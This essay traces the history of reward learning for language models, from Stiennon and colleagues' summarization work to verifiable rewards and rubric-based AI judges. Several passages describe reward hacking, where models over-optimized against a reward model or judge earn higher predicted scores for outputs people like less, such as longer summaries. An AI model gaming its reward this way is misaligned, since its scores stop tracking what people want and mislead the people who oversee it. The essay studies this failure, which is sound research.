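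In 61% of cases, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the ones Reddit users had written. For a model ten times as large that was trained to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. For a larger model trained on comparisons, it was about 70%, which fell to about 65% when the researchers corrected for the longer summaries that model had learned to write. Labelers also rated summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and the models trained on comparisons did better on all four.

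Stiennon and colleagues then tested what happens when a model is optimized too strongly against the reward model. They trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the original model, and had labelers compare each one's summaries with the human-written ones. With a little optimization, people liked the summaries more. With more, the reward model predicted further improvement but people's preference fell, and eventually higher predicted scores went with summaries that people liked less. Gao and colleagues later measured this effect in detail, using a gold reward model in place of the labelers.

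This failure differs from the copying of 2019. Here the reward model predicted the labelers' preferences wrongly, so fresh human judgments easily exposed the error. In 2019 the reward model predicted its labelers' preferences quite well, but the labelers were rewarding the wrong thing. More grading by the same people cannot reveal that kind of mistake.

ROUGE again did badly, agreeing with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation and about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained on comparisons. When the researchers selected summaries for high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected for the learned reward. This makes summarization a better example of a goal that nobody knows how to code than any behavior in the 2017 paper. Researchers had used a coded objective for years, and the learned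 reward beat it when people judged the results, whereas for the backflip OpenAI offered only one pair of animations.

### What trains language models now

Two years later, OpenAI used the same methods to train InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI first trained it to imitate answers written by people, then to score highly on a reward model fitted to human comparisons. This became the standard recipe, but developers have since changed nearly every part of it. Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who had worked together on open language models at the research institute Ai2, reviewed the published recipes in a 2026 episode of the Interconnects podcast, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Lambert guessed that developers still use some human comparisons, but that data generated by models has a much bigger role and reward models are no longer the main target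 of training.

Their main replacement is the verifiable reward, in which a program checks whether a mathematics answer is right or code passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this central to its training with its R1 model in January 2025. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists for mathematics, programming and other fields, then merging them into one general model. To merge them, developers have the general model write its own answers and train it to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for each word.

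There seems to be no public breakdown of how much training relies on each kind of feedback. The merging step makes such a share hard to define, because a human comparison may influence the final model only through a specialist model it helped train. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still use large amounts of learning from human feedback. In the podcast, Timbers pointed to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers kept a traditional human-feedback stage and reported large gains from it. He suspected that other developers had dropped this stage partly because of fashion.

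Preference data can also be produced without a person judging each comparison. Timbers described how Ai2 did this for its Olmo 3 model by taking answers from a larger and a smaller model of the same family and treating the larger model's answer as the better one. NotYourRL tried the same approach in Minecraft, always ranking a person's play above the agent's, but it seems to work much better for language.

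For open-ended questions, many developers now use written lists of criteria, called rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form in which each question has its own criteria and weights, and a judging model answers yes or no to each criterion. An answer to a medical question might gain three points for telling the patient to see a doctor and lose two for naming a drug without its risks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models fitted to preferences apply more widely than program-checked rewards but can be hard to interpret. It adds that recent technical reports suggest rubrics, judging models and program checks all have a practical role in large-scale training.

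A rubric makes part of the goal explicit, so people can read it and argue about it. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics also make training depend strongly on the quality of the judge. The paper adds that even in mathematics, where answers can be checked, a developer still has to decide what to reward, since they may also care about style or length.

Success is also hard to measure when the same AI judge both trains a model and grades it. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on 402 difficult instructions, with about seven criteria each. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, at a cost of about 12 dollars. The average score in training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined. To find out whether the gain depended on the judge, the researchers had the models answer again and an OpenAI model grade the new answers. The OpenAI model also favored the trained model,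 but the researchers called the check inconclusive because both the answers and the judge had changed.

A second AI judge can share the first one's errors, just as a second person watching through the same camera can. If both models overrate confident writing, they will agree with each other and both be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares possible judges with the majority vote of a reference panel on 2,000 medical and science questions, and counts wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected criteria separately. Wrong acceptances are probably worse for training, because a model can learn to produce more of whatever its judge wrongly accepts. But agreement with the panel is evidence of agreement with people only to the extent that the panel represents them.

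Stiennon and colleagues compared a learned judge directly with people. On news summaries, their larger reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). But when a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time and the reward model only 63%. A judge can therefore match people's average agreement and still have a bias that training will exploit. The reward model was also trained on comparisons by the same group of labelers, so these figures are a poor guide to how well a general-purpose model applying a rubric agrees with people today.

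Developers still test language models with head-to-head comparisons, though these are no longer the main source of training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports hundreds of paired comparisons with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chinese writing tasks such as reports and news stories, where no program can check which text is better.

### A change in 2017 or with language models

The language work grew directly out of the 2017 paper. Ziegler and colleagues adopted its method of asking people for choices and gave a similar reason for the research, that reward learning is key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe for real tasks. They described the earlier experiments as limited to fairly simple simulated environments. On this account, the 2017 paper began a program that was always meant for something like language, and Christiano's earlier essay on a question-answering system supports that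 view.

But language researchers could have got the same idea from other work. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modeling to research on ranking search results. Programs in that field had learned from people's explicit judgments since at least 1994, and later from which links people clicked. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2018 project that trained a translation system on human ratings, and another group trained a summarizer on human ratings while Ziegler's group was doing the same. Given these projects and the 2012 dialogue system, it is unlikely that the backflip was how people learned that machines could be taught goals nobody can code.

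The larger change after 2017 was in which experiments researchers treated as their main result. Christiano and colleagues measured performance on tasks with hidden scores and showed the unscored behaviors on video. Stiennon and colleagues instead based their main results on human judgments of an unscored task, and supported them with agreement rates, corrections for length and tests of the reward model. They had little choice about much of this, because the available score was known to be bad, whereas researchers who worked with simulated robots still had hidden scores and mostly used them.

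That change is also less complete than it looked in 2022. Once programs could check mathematics and code at scale, developers moved much of their training to those tasks, where an objective can be coded. For other tasks, they have begun to write the goals down as criteria in words. Human comparisons remain useful mainly for what those criteria leave out, which is close to the use that Akrour's and Wilson's groups proposed for them in 2012.
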